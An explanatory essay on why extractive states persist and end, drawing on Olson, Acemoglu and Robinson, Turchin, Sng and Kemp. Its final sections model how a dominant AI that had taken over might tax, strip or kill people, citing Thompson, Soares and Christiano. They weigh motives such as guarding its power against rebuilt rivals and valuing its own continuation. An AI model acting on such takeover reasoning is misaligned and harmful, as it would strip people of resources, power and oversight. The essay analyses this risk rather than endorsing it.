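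This is less damaging than it may sound, because Dell had already reported that the consumption estimate was not significant when she controlled for longitude and latitude. Conley and Kelly did not retest her result for stunting, which rests on many more districts. But Dell again treated each district as independent when she calculated that result's uncertainty, and Conley and Kelly warn that this can make such estimates look more precise than they are. They did not retest the studies of the Congo and Java.

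Two of the other studies were by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson. They found that former colonies that were relatively rich in 1500 are relatively poor today, but the p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.19 when Conley and Kelly controlled for latitude and world region. This test may be too strict, because if colonisers set up extractive institutions across most of a region, comparing former colonies within that region removes part of the effect being measured. Conley and Kelly caution that failing to find a significant effect does not show that there was none.

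The other was *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), in which the three economists argued that Europeans set up extractive institutions where disease kept them from settling, and that those institutions persisted. They used the death rates of early European settlers to separate the effect of institutions on income from the effect of income on institutions. The paper's p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.25 in the same test.

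The economist David Albouy had raised a different objection to that study in 2012. He found that 36 of its 64 countries had death rates borrowed from other countries, and that some rates came from soldiers on campaign, who died more often than soldiers in barracks. When he adjusted for these problems, the relationship between death rates and institutions became unreliable. Acemoglu and his co-authors replied that Albouy had dropped almost 60% of their sample and classified campaigns inconsistently. They also showed that the relationship held when they capped the highest, most doubtful death rates, though a cap is a better fix for extreme values than for borrowed ones.

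### How extraction passes to new hands

Historians can trace some of the ways extraction passed from one group to another without comparing distant centuries. The simplest is that new rulers take over what their predecessors built. Abad and Maurer point out in *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America* that Spain adapted institutions from before the conquest. It took the word mita from the Incas, whose subjects had owed the state several months of work a year, though Spain chose the districts for its own draft independently.

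A ruler may use a means of extraction that he would never have paid to create. Suppose a register of households costs 100 coins to compile and lets a ruler collect ten more coins a year. A ruler with an effective discount rate of 5% values that income at 200 coins, so he pays for the register. His successor fears a coup and has an effective rate of 20%, so he values the same income at only 50 coins. He wouldn't have paid for the register, but he inherits it free and uses it, and other short-sighted rulers after him can do the same.

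Peru's first independent government abolished the tribute that Spain had collected from indigenous people. But the republic soon needed money, and in 1826 it brought the tribute back under another name. It kept the tribute until 1854, when it had another source of income from exports of guano, a fertiliser made from bird droppings.

The beneficiaries also have to cooperate with one another. Suppose landowners agree to return each other's runaway workers. One who hires a runaway gains three coins at once, but his neighbours then stop returning his own runaways, which costs him one coin a year from then on. He keeps to the agreement if his effective discount rate is below about 33%. A familiar rule helps because everybody already knows what counts as breaking it. But a newcomer with no bound workers loses nothing by hiring runaways. Abad and Maurer describe a similar case in Peru, where Spanish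 settlers who arrived too late to receive forced labour offered wages and drew workers away.

Reform may change a law without removing the people who benefited from it. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish the formal power that laws and constitutions give from the actual power that comes from money, organisation and weapons. They argue that an elite that loses formal power may invest more in actual power to compensate.

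Suppose a law that keeps workers on the land is worth 100 coins to landowners, who can spend money on bribes, newspapers and armed men to defend it. Their chance of success depends on z, the amount by which their spending exceeds the advantage that the vote gives to workers, also measured in coins:

chance of success = 1 − e^(−z/20).

If z is zero or less, they fail. They keep spending until another coin adds only one coin to their expected gain, which happens when z is about 32.

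| Workers' advantage from the vote | Landowners' spending | Chance that the law survives | Landowners' expected gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 80% | 48 |
| 10 | 42 | 80% | 38 |
| 40 | 72 | 80% | 8 |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Small and medium reforms cost the landowners money but leave the workers no freer, while a large enough reform makes the landowners give up. Acemoglu and Robinson's model has the same feature. They use the term "captured democracy" for a democracy whose economic rules still favour the old elite.

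Patience makes capture more likely. The 100 coins could be the present value of ten coins a year at an effective discount rate of 10%. If the landowners were more patient and the rate were 5%, the law would be worth 200 coins, and they would spend enough to give it a 90% chance of surviving. They would give up only if the workers' advantage exceeded about 134. The landowners also have to act together. If ten families shared the benefit of the first law equally and each decided alone what to spend, none would spend anything, because each extra coin a family spent would raise its own expected gain by at most half a coin.

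Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South. The Civil War ended slavery in 1865, and Black men soon gained the vote. Federal troops helped enforce their new rights, but the last troops protecting Republican state governments withdrew in 1877. White landowners and their allies used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to take back control. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Southern states punished unemployed people as vagrants and made it an offence to hire a worker away from his employer, which gave legal force to the landowners' agreement not to compete for workers. After slavery, many Black farmers could move or bargain over their share of a crop, but landowners still used political power to hold down what they paid for labour.

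The same families often remained rich. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021), Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson used census records to compare white southern families that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different amounts of that wealth in slaves. By 1870 the larger slaveholders had lost much more. Their sons had almost caught up with the sons of the other families by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

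This recovery did not depend only on control of government. Ager and his co-authors suggest that marriages and connections with other elite families helped, and they find less evidence that fathers passed on business skills. Since they compared rich white families with one another, their results can't show how much of the recovered wealth came from extraction. For example, a son without a plantation might have recovered his father's position by marrying into a merchant's family, while landowners profited from the labour laws.

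## Why do extractive states end?

Most rulers expect to lose their income if their state collapses, so the risk of collapse limits how far ahead even a secure ruling family can plan. Some elites do keep extracting after a collapse, as Southern landowners did after the Confederacy fell.

### How long states last

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) examined 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found that empires end at a roughly constant rate, so one that has lasted 200 years is no more likely to fall next year than one that has lasted 20. Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* gives their mean life as 220 years, with a range from 30 years for the Yuen-Yuen, nomads of Central Asia, to 1,000 years for Elam, in what is now Iran.

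A mean life of 220 years implies a yearly hazard of 1/220, or about 0.45%. The chance of surviving another t years is e^(−t/220). *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years and also found a roughly constant hazard, but a mean life of 298 years.

| Further years | Chance of surviving if the mean life is 220 years | Chance of surviving if the mean life is 298 years |
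|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 71% |
| 200 | 40% | 51% |
| 500 | 10% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3% |

Rulers are replaced much faster than empires end. *Here today, gone tomorrow* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 also ended at a constant rate, and half ended within ten years. That is a hazard of about 7% a year, about 15 times the hazard for Arbesman's empires. With a ρ of 2%, an emperor who cared only about his own reign would have an effective discount rate of about 9%, high enough that he would sell the herd in the cattle chief's place. An emperor who cared equally about every later ruler of his state would have a rate of about 2.5% and would keep the herd.

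*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) disputes the constant rate, finding that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The study used two databases, one of 324 states from between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE and another of 291, according to co-author Luke Kemp in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (Bangladesh Post, 2025). The pattern remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived.

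A moderate rise in risk could easily go undetected in a sample of 41 empires. Ciliberti's larger sample fits a constant rate well, but he took the mean from the data he was testing, which makes a good fit more likely. He also acknowledges that passing the test doesn't prove the rate was constant. The rise Scheffer and colleagues found could be partly an illusion, because states that collapsed within a few years left few records and may be missing from the databases. That would make young states look safer than they were. But the sturdiest states last longest, so the data could also understate how much each state weakens.

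The dates are a bigger problem. Arbesman's list gives Rome 400 years and the Byzantine Empire 350, while in Ciliberti's data each lasted just over a thousand. The list dates empires from their "adulthood" rather than their founding, which probably explains part of the difference. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) leaves out 30 societies because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not have been states, including Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived in Ciliberti's data. Leaving out such long-lived societies could make old states look more fragile than they were.

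Kemp also counts very different events as the end of a state. If a general replaces the emperor but keeps his government, the dataset records the end of one state and the start of another. It also records an end when an invasion destroys the government. Kemp plans to separate the two kinds of event in later versions.

### A ruling group that stops fighting for itself

The North African historian Ibn Khaldun thought that ruling groups weaken because of their own success. In the *Muqaddimah* (1377), he called people's willingness to fight for one another *asabiyya*, or group solidarity. Tribes in harsh country have plenty of it, because their members survive only by defending each other. Such a tribe can conquer a rich kingdom whose people have left their defence to others.

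Ibn Khaldun thought most dynasties lasted three generations of about 40 years each before a tougher tribe replaced them. In his account, the founder's companions expect to share power, but his heirs push them aside and hire soldiers instead. The heirs' children grow up in palaces and have never fought beside anyone. The ruler raises taxes to pay for soldiers and luxury, and people produce less.

The earlier tax example illustrates the trap. Once people have adjusted, a 25% tax brings in 19 coins a year. If hired soldiers raise the ruler's costs to 24 coins, he has to charge 40%. No rate brings in more than 25 coins a year for long. A ruler who needs 30 can charge 80% and collect 53 coins in the first year, but he will later get only 16 a year. He may do this even if he foresees the fall in revenue, because he won't survive the year without an army.

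Ibn Khaldun's account fits the dynasties he knew best. The Almohads, from the Atlas mountains, took Marrakesh from the Almoravids in 1147 and lost it to another Berber people, the Marinids, in 1269. Peter Turchin, an ecologist turned historian, offered broader support in 2003. He found that large European states had usually begun on long-lasting frontiers between hostile peoples, where he expected danger to build solidarity.

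A general limit of 120 years is too short. Half of Ciliberti's empires lasted at least 210 years, and the Ottoman dynasty lasted about six centuries. Critics also object that nobody can measure solidarity directly. If historians infer from a victory that the winners had more solidarity, no battle can count against the theory. Turchin partly answers this objection by using frontiers, which a historian can locate without knowing who won.

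### Too many people who expect to rule

Turchin's explanation for recurring crises builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone. In peaceful times the population grows, so wages fall and rents rise. Landowners prosper and have more children who expect high office, and newly rich families want office too, but the number of posts grows more slowly than the number of candidates. Disappointed candidates form factions, and some lead popular revolts. The government, having spent heavily to keep them loyal, can't pay its army.

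A small surplus of candidates can grow quickly. If 120 people compete for 100 posts and the number of candidates grows by 1% a year, after a century there are about 325 candidates, and the number who fail has risen from 20 to 225. Each family still gains by seeking a post for another son, although all of them would suffer in a civil war. Like boats in an open fishery, families that expect the others to keep seeking posts won't be restrained by a longer horizon.

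If the number of candidates grows by 2% a year, the surplus reaches the same size in about 50 years. Turchin uses this to explain why dynasties of nomadic origin, whose leaders had many wives and sons, often lasted only about a century.

The theory predicts that falling wages and a growing surplus of candidates will come before a breakdown. In 2009, Turchin and Sergey Nefedov examined eight cycles in England, France, Rome and Russia. England fits quite well, since its population roughly doubled between the 1520s and 1640, university attendance rose, and civil war broke out in 1642. Wismayer, drawing on Kemp's work, reports in *Humanity's Endgame* that people who had failed the civil service examinations led several rebellions in China. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping rebels in the 1850s, had failed them four times.

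Critics answer that religion and war explain many of the same crises, and that historians can only guess how many people wanted high office in a medieval kingdom. The timing is also imprecise. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) notes that the result from Scheffer and his co-authors agrees with the 100 to 300 years that Turchin and his colleagues allow for a cycle, but most results would agree with a range that wide.

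*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of the Old World that includes this kind of competition. The first states in the model would last about 500 years if nobody conquered them. Their successors last only about 200, because they begin with larger populations and run out of posts sooner. About 30% of the modelled states collapse from within, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest all collapse from within, since few rivals are strong enough to invade them. The model assumes that a surplus of elites destroys states, so it can't confirm that this happened, but it suggests that most states could fall to conquerors even if Turchin is right.

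### Officials who keep what they collect

A patient ruler still has to collect taxes through other people. Sng (2014), in *Size and dynastic decline*, argues that relying on officials weakened the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644. He treats the emperor as a stationary bandit in Olson's sense, with good reason to spare his subjects. The officials have shorter horizons and a smaller stake in the country, so they take what they can, especially from people too poor to protect themselves. The emperor can't easily stop officials far from the capital. To prevent a revolt, he keeps official taxes low enough that people can also bear what the officials take.

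Growth can then leave the government poorer. Suppose peasants revolt if they have to pay more than 30% of what they produce. If they produce goods worth 100 coins and officials steal 10, the emperor can safely take 20. If production doubles, the peasants will put up with paying 60, but officials have more to steal and are harder to watch. If they steal 45, the emperor can take only 15.

Sng's 2011 draft illustrates how hard it was for Beijing to monitor its officials. When the Taiping rebels captured Wuchang in 1853, the news took eight days to reach Beijing, about 1,000 kilometres away. Sng finds that regions further from Beijing paid less land tax per head and had fewer counties for their area, even after he controlled for other regional differences.

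China's population grew from under 150 million in 1650 to over 400 million in 1850, but tax revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and then fell steadily. The government began to cut back on public goods in the second half of that century, before the rebellions that began in 1796, so the rebellions can't have caused the first cuts. Meanwhile, people kept paying officials. Sng cites an estimate that corruption consumed 22% of the country's agricultural output in 1873.

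Japan's Tokugawa shoguns were also secure dictators, but they ruled a much smaller country. Sng and Moriguchi find that the shoguns taxed more per head and provided more local public goods, and that their revenue grew with the population.

Low Chinese taxes have other possible explanations. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor promised to freeze the number of adults liable for the head tax, and his successors were reluctant to break an ancestor's promise. Rising prices then reduced what the fixed sums could buy. Low taxes may also have suited an emperor who could confiscate anyone's property. Officials had little reason to trust him to keep paying a high salary, so he could pay them little and let them collect extra. Even if Sng is right about the treasury, the dynasty survived more than a century and a half after its revenue began to fall. His argument explains why the Qing state was weak when rebels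 and foreign armies attacked it, but does not show how long it would have lasted without them.

### Inequality as a weakness

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that extraction itself makes states fragile. He calls states organised by violence and hierarchy "Goliaths". According to Wismayer, Kemp thinks they arise where people depend on resources that are easy to see, steal and store, where a few people can control the best weapons, and where others can't easily leave. Grain, bronze and a river valley bordered by desert would meet all three conditions. These conditions closely match the definition of a dominant actor.

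In Kemp's account, a ruling group in this position takes more and more of the surplus. Its members compete for status, while everybody else loses any reason to defend the state. The state is then destroyed by a drought or an invasion that a more equal society would survive. The theory predicts that states will become more fragile as inequality grows, and that many people will be better off after a collapse.

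Kemp's evidence includes the rise in a state's risk of ending over its first two centuries. He also cites an estimate that inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three quarters of the way to the highest level possible. The Tyee (2025) reports his finding that people ate better and grew taller after the western empire fell. He also found that larger states were more fragile. The Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse* quotes him as saying that the average state lasted 326 years and the largest only 155.

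Most of these facts have other explanations. The western empire's population also shrank, leaving survivors with more land and livestock each, so they might have grown taller even if taxes had stayed the same. Large states often grow by rapid conquest, which may leave them with hostile subjects however much they take from them. The ageing result doesn't show that inequality is the cause either. Scheffer and colleagues list inequality, extractive institutions, environmental damage and growing complexity as possible causes, and they did not test them against one another.

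Kemp also mentions research on the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west. Shortly before these societies collapsed, their populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks. The Neolithic farmers had no states, so a society can lose resilience without state taxation.

The two halves of the Roman Empire are harder for Kemp to explain. Both had emperors, great landowners and heavy taxes, but the western empire fell in the fifth century and the eastern one lasted until 1453. The east had a capital that was much easier to defend, and it kept Egypt's revenue for another two centuries. The journalist Andrew Lynch placed *Goliath's Curse* in the "great unifying theory" genre, and such theories tend to explain cases like this poorly.

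### Invaders, droughts and plagues

Many extractive states may have ended because of invasions, droughts or epidemics, with extraction playing no part. Ciliberti estimated the size of the empires he studied by counting the modern countries each covered. On average, they grew for the first 80% of their existence, and those that lasted less than three centuries did not shrink before they fell. He infers that a large empire is more likely to fall because of a rare external event, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, than through gradual decline.

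But an empire can weaken without losing territory. China's borders were near their widest in the later eighteenth century, when Qing revenue was already falling. Other researchers also find more territorial decline than Ciliberti does. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits a single curve of rise, peak and decline to several kinds of empire. The curve fits both short-lived wartime empires and ones that lasted for centuries, so it does little to explain why empires decline.

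Extraction may determine which shocks are fatal to a state. Tim Kohler, a co-author of the ageing study, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, and that whether they cause collapse depends on what is happening inside a society.

Suppose a serious shock, such as an invasion or a drought, comes once every 50 years on average. If each shock has a 10% chance of destroying a well-supported state and a 40% chance of destroying one hated for its extraction, the first would last 500 years on average and the second 125. Extraction would then have shortened the state's life by three quarters, even though historians would find an invasion or a drought at the end of every such state.

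The Aztecs demanded tribute from the peoples they had conquered, and when Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, tens of thousands of the Aztecs' enemies and subjects joined him. Smallpox then killed many of the defenders, and the Spanish and their allies conquered the Aztec state. It is hard to say whether that state would have survived if it had demanded less tribute, because smallpox also devastated peoples who had never collected any.

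A severe shock doesn't always end an extractive state. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348–50, and the monarchy survived. Parliament tried to hold down wages, and peasants revolted against a new poll tax in 1381. The crown defeated them, but labour was scarce and serfs could find better terms elsewhere, so serfdom, one of the regime's main forms of extraction, had largely disappeared by 1500.

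### Conquerors who keep the tax collectors

When an extractive regime falls, the extraction usually continues under its successor. When Arab armies took Egypt from the Byzantine Empire in the 640s, they kept its local tax officials, many of whom went on writing their records in Greek. The Manchu founders of the Qing dynasty relied on the Ming dynasty's tax registers, and Spain turned an Inca labour duty into the mita, a colonial system of forced labour.

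The lifespans of states therefore understate how long extraction lasts. If states end at Arbesman's rate but three out of four successors keep the old tax system, the system lasts 880 years on average instead of 220. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 32%, compared with 1% for the state. If only half the successors keep it, the chance is about 10%. Nobody has measured what share of successors keep the old tax system, and Kemp's dataset can't provide that figure until it separates changes of ruler from real collapses.

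Some collapses free people for a time. The Tyee describes a few as almost tranquil, notable mostly because the tax collectors had gone. In much of western Europe, the Roman land tax faded over the two centuries after the empire fell, since the new kings paid their followers in land and needed less money. Landlords still collected rents and labour from the peasants, so part of the extraction had moved from the state to them.

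### What restraint is worth to a ruler

Restraint at the top did not save the Qing dynasty. Its emperors kept official taxes light, as Olson would expect of secure rulers, and it lasted 268 years. The Tokugawa shoguns taxed more heavily and lasted 265. Two cases can't settle much, especially when Western powers helped to weaken both regimes, but light taxes clearly did not buy the Qing many extra years. Restraint by one ruler leaves more for officials and ambitious families to take, unless somebody can control them. (Whether AI could do that work is a separate question.)

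Venice controlled its rulers better than most states and lasted about a thousand years. Its leading families elected the doge and surrounded him with councils that could block or punish him. The families also watched one another, like the captains in Myerson's court. The doge was usually old when elected, so his own short horizon can't explain why the state lasted. Venice's lagoon also protected it from most armies. Despite the controls on its rulers, Venice extracted a good deal from its overseas subjects.

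Modern data provide weak evidence that constrained governments last longer. *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* uses two centuries of regime changes to predict a median life of 69 years for full autocracies and 244 for full democracies. The margins of error are wide, at 62 and 310 years, and the figure for democracies is longer than the period the data cover. Most full democracies are also rich, which may itself help them last.

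A ruler who could make his state last longer by taking less might still not think it worth the cost. Suppose he could double its expected life from 220 years to 440 by giving up part of his income every year. The present-value formula gives the most he would agree to lose:

| Whose income the ruler cares about | Discount rate ρ | Largest share of income he would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Only his own, with a 7% yearly hazard | 2% | 2.5% |
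| His own and every later ruler's equally | 2% | 9% |
| His own and every later ruler's equally | 0.5% | 24% |

If the only reward for taking less is a state that lasts longer, a ruler who discounts the future at 2% a year (ρ = 2%) would give up less than a tenth of his income, even if he values his distant successors as much as himself. The weakening that Scheffer and his co-authors describe takes about two centuries, and a loss of 1,000 coins 200 years from now is worth only 18 coins to him today, even without allowing for the risk that the state falls sooner. He would have to be far more patient before he gave up much of his income.

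## Would a dominant AI keep people productive or strip them of resources?

Past kings and emperors needed people to grow food, pay taxes and fight, however secure their rule was. An AI that came to rule might need none of this, so its patience alone may not determine how it treats people.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies Olson's reasoning to an AI far more capable than any person. The AI's goal, such as making paper clips, requires resources and gives no weight to human welfare. Thompson, an economist, argues that such an AI would hold back under fairly weak conditions, whereas many AI safety researchers expect it to kill everyone or take permanent control. In his example, the AI needs zinc, which people mine and own, and can either buy it or steal it.

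### When people can punish the AI or leave it

Thompson begins with an AI that governments can still punish, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI buys zinc instead of stealing it only if it expects to be punished for theft. Suppose it could steal zinc worth ten coins. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost the government six coins, the threat is credible and the AI pays. If it would cost fifteen, the AI steals because it expects the government to let the theft go. People may therefore tolerate some theft by the AI, as they tolerate some crime. A government that expected many thefts might still punish the first one at a loss to deter the rest, but Thompson's model covers only a single theft.

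He then supposes that no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs each control a territory. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their mining to a rival's territory, and the local AI collects much less from then on. A patient AI therefore takes little enough each year that people prefer to stay.

The threat to leave works only if a rival would take less. Thompson assumes one would, suggesting that it might need less zinc or be more benevolent. People must also be able to move what they own, and a mine, like a farmer's field, is hard to move.

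Rivalry could also make things worse. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, Paul Christiano calls conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die out after an AI takeover. An AI that seizes resources a few days before its rivals may get a much larger share, even if the AIs as a group gain nothing by hurrying. Olson's king had the same reason to strip a border district he might lose. Unlike Thompson's AIs, which compete for what people will produce, Christiano's compete for the land and energy that people live on.

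### A single AI with no rivals

If people can neither punish the AI nor leave it, Thompson expects it to behave like Olson's stationary bandit. Let S be its gain from taking everything once, T its yearly gain from taxing people, and s what it can still collect each year from people it has ruined. Taxing for ever is worth T / (1 − δ), where δ is the AI's discount factor. Taking everything now is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). Taxing is worth at least as much if

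δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

Suppose S is 100 coins, T is 30 and s is 5. The threshold is then 70/95, or about 0.74. By taxing, the AI gives up 70 coins this year to get an extra 25 in every later year, a return of about 36%. With a ρ of 2%, it would tax people unless its yearly hazard of losing power was above about 25%. Few of the rulers described so far faced a hazard that high.

Thompson concludes that such an AI would be a "rational autocrat" rather than a ravager. Even if it enslaved people, he adds, it would give them food, health care and education as long as these increased what it could take. But it would have no reason to provide more, or to tax below the rate that brings in the most revenue.

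Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for instance by fixing a maximum tax, so that people would invest more. Human rulers have done this, but they usually needed somebody, like the captains in Myerson's court, who could punish them for breaking the promise. Since nobody could punish this AI, it would have to alter itself so that it couldn't break the promise, in a way people could check.

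### An AI with only one chance to take

In what Thompson calls the bleakest case, the AI is as strong as before but has only one chance to take anything. This might happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same people. People can protect themselves by mining only what they need to survive. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it has to pay in advance to get more.

Whether the AI buys zinc from people depends on how much it values zinc that arrives later. Suppose buying the zinc is worth 20 coins to the AI on delivery, and it could earn 15 now by ignoring people and doing something else. It buys if its discount factor for the time until delivery is at least 15/20, or 0.75. Thompson takes the idea from Peter Leeson's research on west central Africa before colonial rule. Villagers there kept little worth stealing, and stronger traders from nearer the coast gave them goods on credit,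 to be repaid in ivory and rubber that the villagers had yet to collect.

A miner who expects to lose his surplus has his own reason to produce little, so people don't need to organise a strike. In the model, people do better when the AI pays them in advance than when it taxes them for ever, although Thompson describes being paid in advance as the worse position.

The weakness of this case is its assumption that the AI can't force people to work. King Leopold's companies had no stock of rubber to steal either, so they forced villagers to collect it. Thompson discusses forced labour only for an AI with a lasting stake in people's output, but an AI strong enough to take everything could probably use force in the one-off case too.

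### If machines can do the work

In Thompson's model, an AI that has ruined people gets only what they can still produce. But an AI that seized a mine might run it with machines, or use the mine's electricity to power more computers. R, the yearly value of the seized resources when machines use them, therefore replaces s in the formula. The table keeps S at 100 and T at 30.

| R, the yearly value of seized resources in machine use | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes people | Highest yearly hazard at which it taxes them, if ρ is 2% |
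|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 25% |
| 15 | 0.82 | 16% |
| 25 | 0.93 | 5% |
| 30 or more | none below 1 | none |

When R is 25, the AI still gives up 70 coins this year to spare people, but it gains only five more coins in each later year. That is a return of about 7%, so only a secure and patient AI would accept it. Once R reaches 30, people are worth no more to the AI than their resources would be without them, so it takes those resources however patient it is.

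Thompson says that unrestrained theft happens only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail at once. If R is at least as large as T, exit and patience offer no protection. Even a patient AI would have no reason to spare people, and rival AIs in the same position would have no reason to take in refugees. Refusing to mine zinc wouldn't hurt an AI that could mine it more cheaply itself. People would be safe only if they could still punish the AI.

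Patience may even make the AI more dangerous. In the table, taking everything brings an immediate gain, but replacing people could be expensive at first. Suppose the AI would have to spend 100 coins on machines that earn 40 coins a year starting next year, and would immediately lose the 30 coins a year it collects in tax. It would give up 130 coins this year to gain ten more in each later year, a return of about 7.7%. The AI would keep people working unless its effective discount rate were below that, so greater patience could lead it to replace them.

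### Is human work worth what people use?

Thompson expects people to remain useful because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An AI might mine zinc better than people do, but it would gain by leaving the mining to them and using its computing power for more valuable tasks that only it can perform, such as engineering for space travel.

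Comparative advantage determines which work people should do if the AI keeps them, but not whether keeping them is worth the land and energy they use. Suppose a mining town produces zinc worth 60 coins a year and the AI takes 30. If the town's electricity could run computers that earn the AI 40, the AI gains by closing the town, even though mining is the work that people there do best. A human employer can't turn a worker's food and house into another worker, so ordinary trade seldom raises this problem.

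Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI could strip people of resources. It would take people apart once it could make something more useful to it from the same matter. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people enjoy having them around.

Thompson and Soares may be describing different periods. An early AI would depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips, so R would be low. As robots improved, R would rise, and a patient AI could tax people for decades, then strip them of their resources once R passed T. People's usefulness would have given them time, which they might use to keep the ability to punish the AI, or to make it care about them.

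An AI might also strip people who were still profitable, because they could threaten its power. Soares points out that a humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another. Suppose the AI has a ρ of 1% and faces no other hazard, but leaving people free adds one percentage point to its yearly hazard. Taxing them for 30 coins a year is worth 30 / 0.02, or 1,500 coins. If R is only 20, using their resources without them is worth 20 / 0.01, or 2,000. An otherwise secure AI would therefore get rid of people to protect its power, just as a secure ruler would block a road. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's essay answers that a superintelligence could police people using very few resources, which would remove this reason to get rid of them.

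Christiano objects that Soares gives no figures. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its plans by about a month. If he is right, an AI that cared about people even slightly would spare them. Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He also suspects an AI with some interest in people might replace them with a version it liked better.

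They disagree about the AI's goals rather than its time horizon. An AI that spared people because doing so took few resources would be acting out of slight kindness, without expecting any return. Still, Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, partly because the AI might discount the future too heavily to wait.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from people, and that they could pay it to limit harm such as pollution. But an AI that needs no human workers may still want the land under people's houses. People could pay it only with something it wanted and couldn't simply take.

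### Human rulers who no longer need workers

A human ruler with enough capable machines would be in the same position as Thompson's AI. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their income from AI will lose their reason to invest in people. They named the idea after the resource curse, in which some states with large oil revenues neglect their citizens because they don't depend on tax revenue.

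Suppose a school has the same cost and return as the irrigation canal in the earlier example, 100 coins for an extra 20 a year in output. A ruler with an effective discount rate of 5% builds it, just as he dug the canal. If machines later take over most skilled work, the same schooling may add only five coins a year. His third of that is worth 33 coins, less than the school costs, so he doesn't build it. His horizon and tax rate haven't changed, but his subjects' work has become less valuable.

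*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in one role after another, they could lose their influence without any single ruler deciding on it or any AI seizing power. A company that kept its human workers out of loyalty might lose business to one that replaced them, and people with less income would have less influence over governments.

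Oil states provide some evidence about how rulers treat people whose work they hardly need. Kuwait and Qatar earn most of their public revenue from oil and gas and rely heavily on foreign labour, yet they give their citizens free health care, subsidies and secure government jobs. Foreign workers there get far less, although the economy depends more on them, so usefulness is not the only thing that protects people.

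Citizens of these states have family ties to their rulers' supporters and can cause trouble if they are unhappy. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, wages and benefits. Pensioners in democracies are also safe without working, because they can vote. The intelligence curse therefore threatens people most if they lose both their economic value and their power to resist or vote. Drago and Laine, and Kulveit and his co-authors, worry that losing one would lead to losing the other. The oil states show that this can take a long time, but their rulers still relied on human soldiers and police.

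### Would an AI be patient?

Thompson expects a dominant AI to be much more patient than a human ruler, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself. Nearly all of its existence would lie in the future. Having backups and no natural lifespan is a good reason to expect a low hazard of death, but it has less bearing on ρ, since designers could build a machine that lasts forever and still values each year half as much as the year before.

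Natural death is also not the main hazard for an AI. Developers often replace their models. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for AI models, leaves Gemini 1.5 Pro out of one test because Google had already withdrawn the model. People couldn't withdraw a dominant AI, but a rival AI might defeat it, and it might want to replace itself with a better version.

Replacement matters less to an AI if its successor has the same goals. An AI that wants paper clips may not mind which machine makes them, so it could value its successor's gains as highly as its own. The heir formula then makes its effective discount rate ρ + h(1 − q), where h is the yearly chance of replacement and q is now the chance that the successor shares its goals. Suppose ρ is 2% and h is 50%. The effective rate is 2% if the successor is certain to share the AI's goals, but 52% if it is certain not to, which is high enough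 for the AI to strip people of resources even in Thompson's original example.

Goals can also have deadlines. Suppose an AI cares only about how much it has collected ten years from now, and doesn't mind when in those years it collects. In Thompson's original model with s at 5, taking everything at once would bring it 145 coins by then, while taxing for nine years and taking everything in the tenth would bring it 370. It would look like a patient autocrat until the last year. If people knew the deadline, they would stop investing before it arrived, which could lead the AI to strip them earlier, as with the colonial governor whose last year was known.

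Thompson's condition also assumes that the AI discounts at a constant rate. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that rationality does not require this. Economists adopted constant-rate discounting because it was easy to work with, and Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary.

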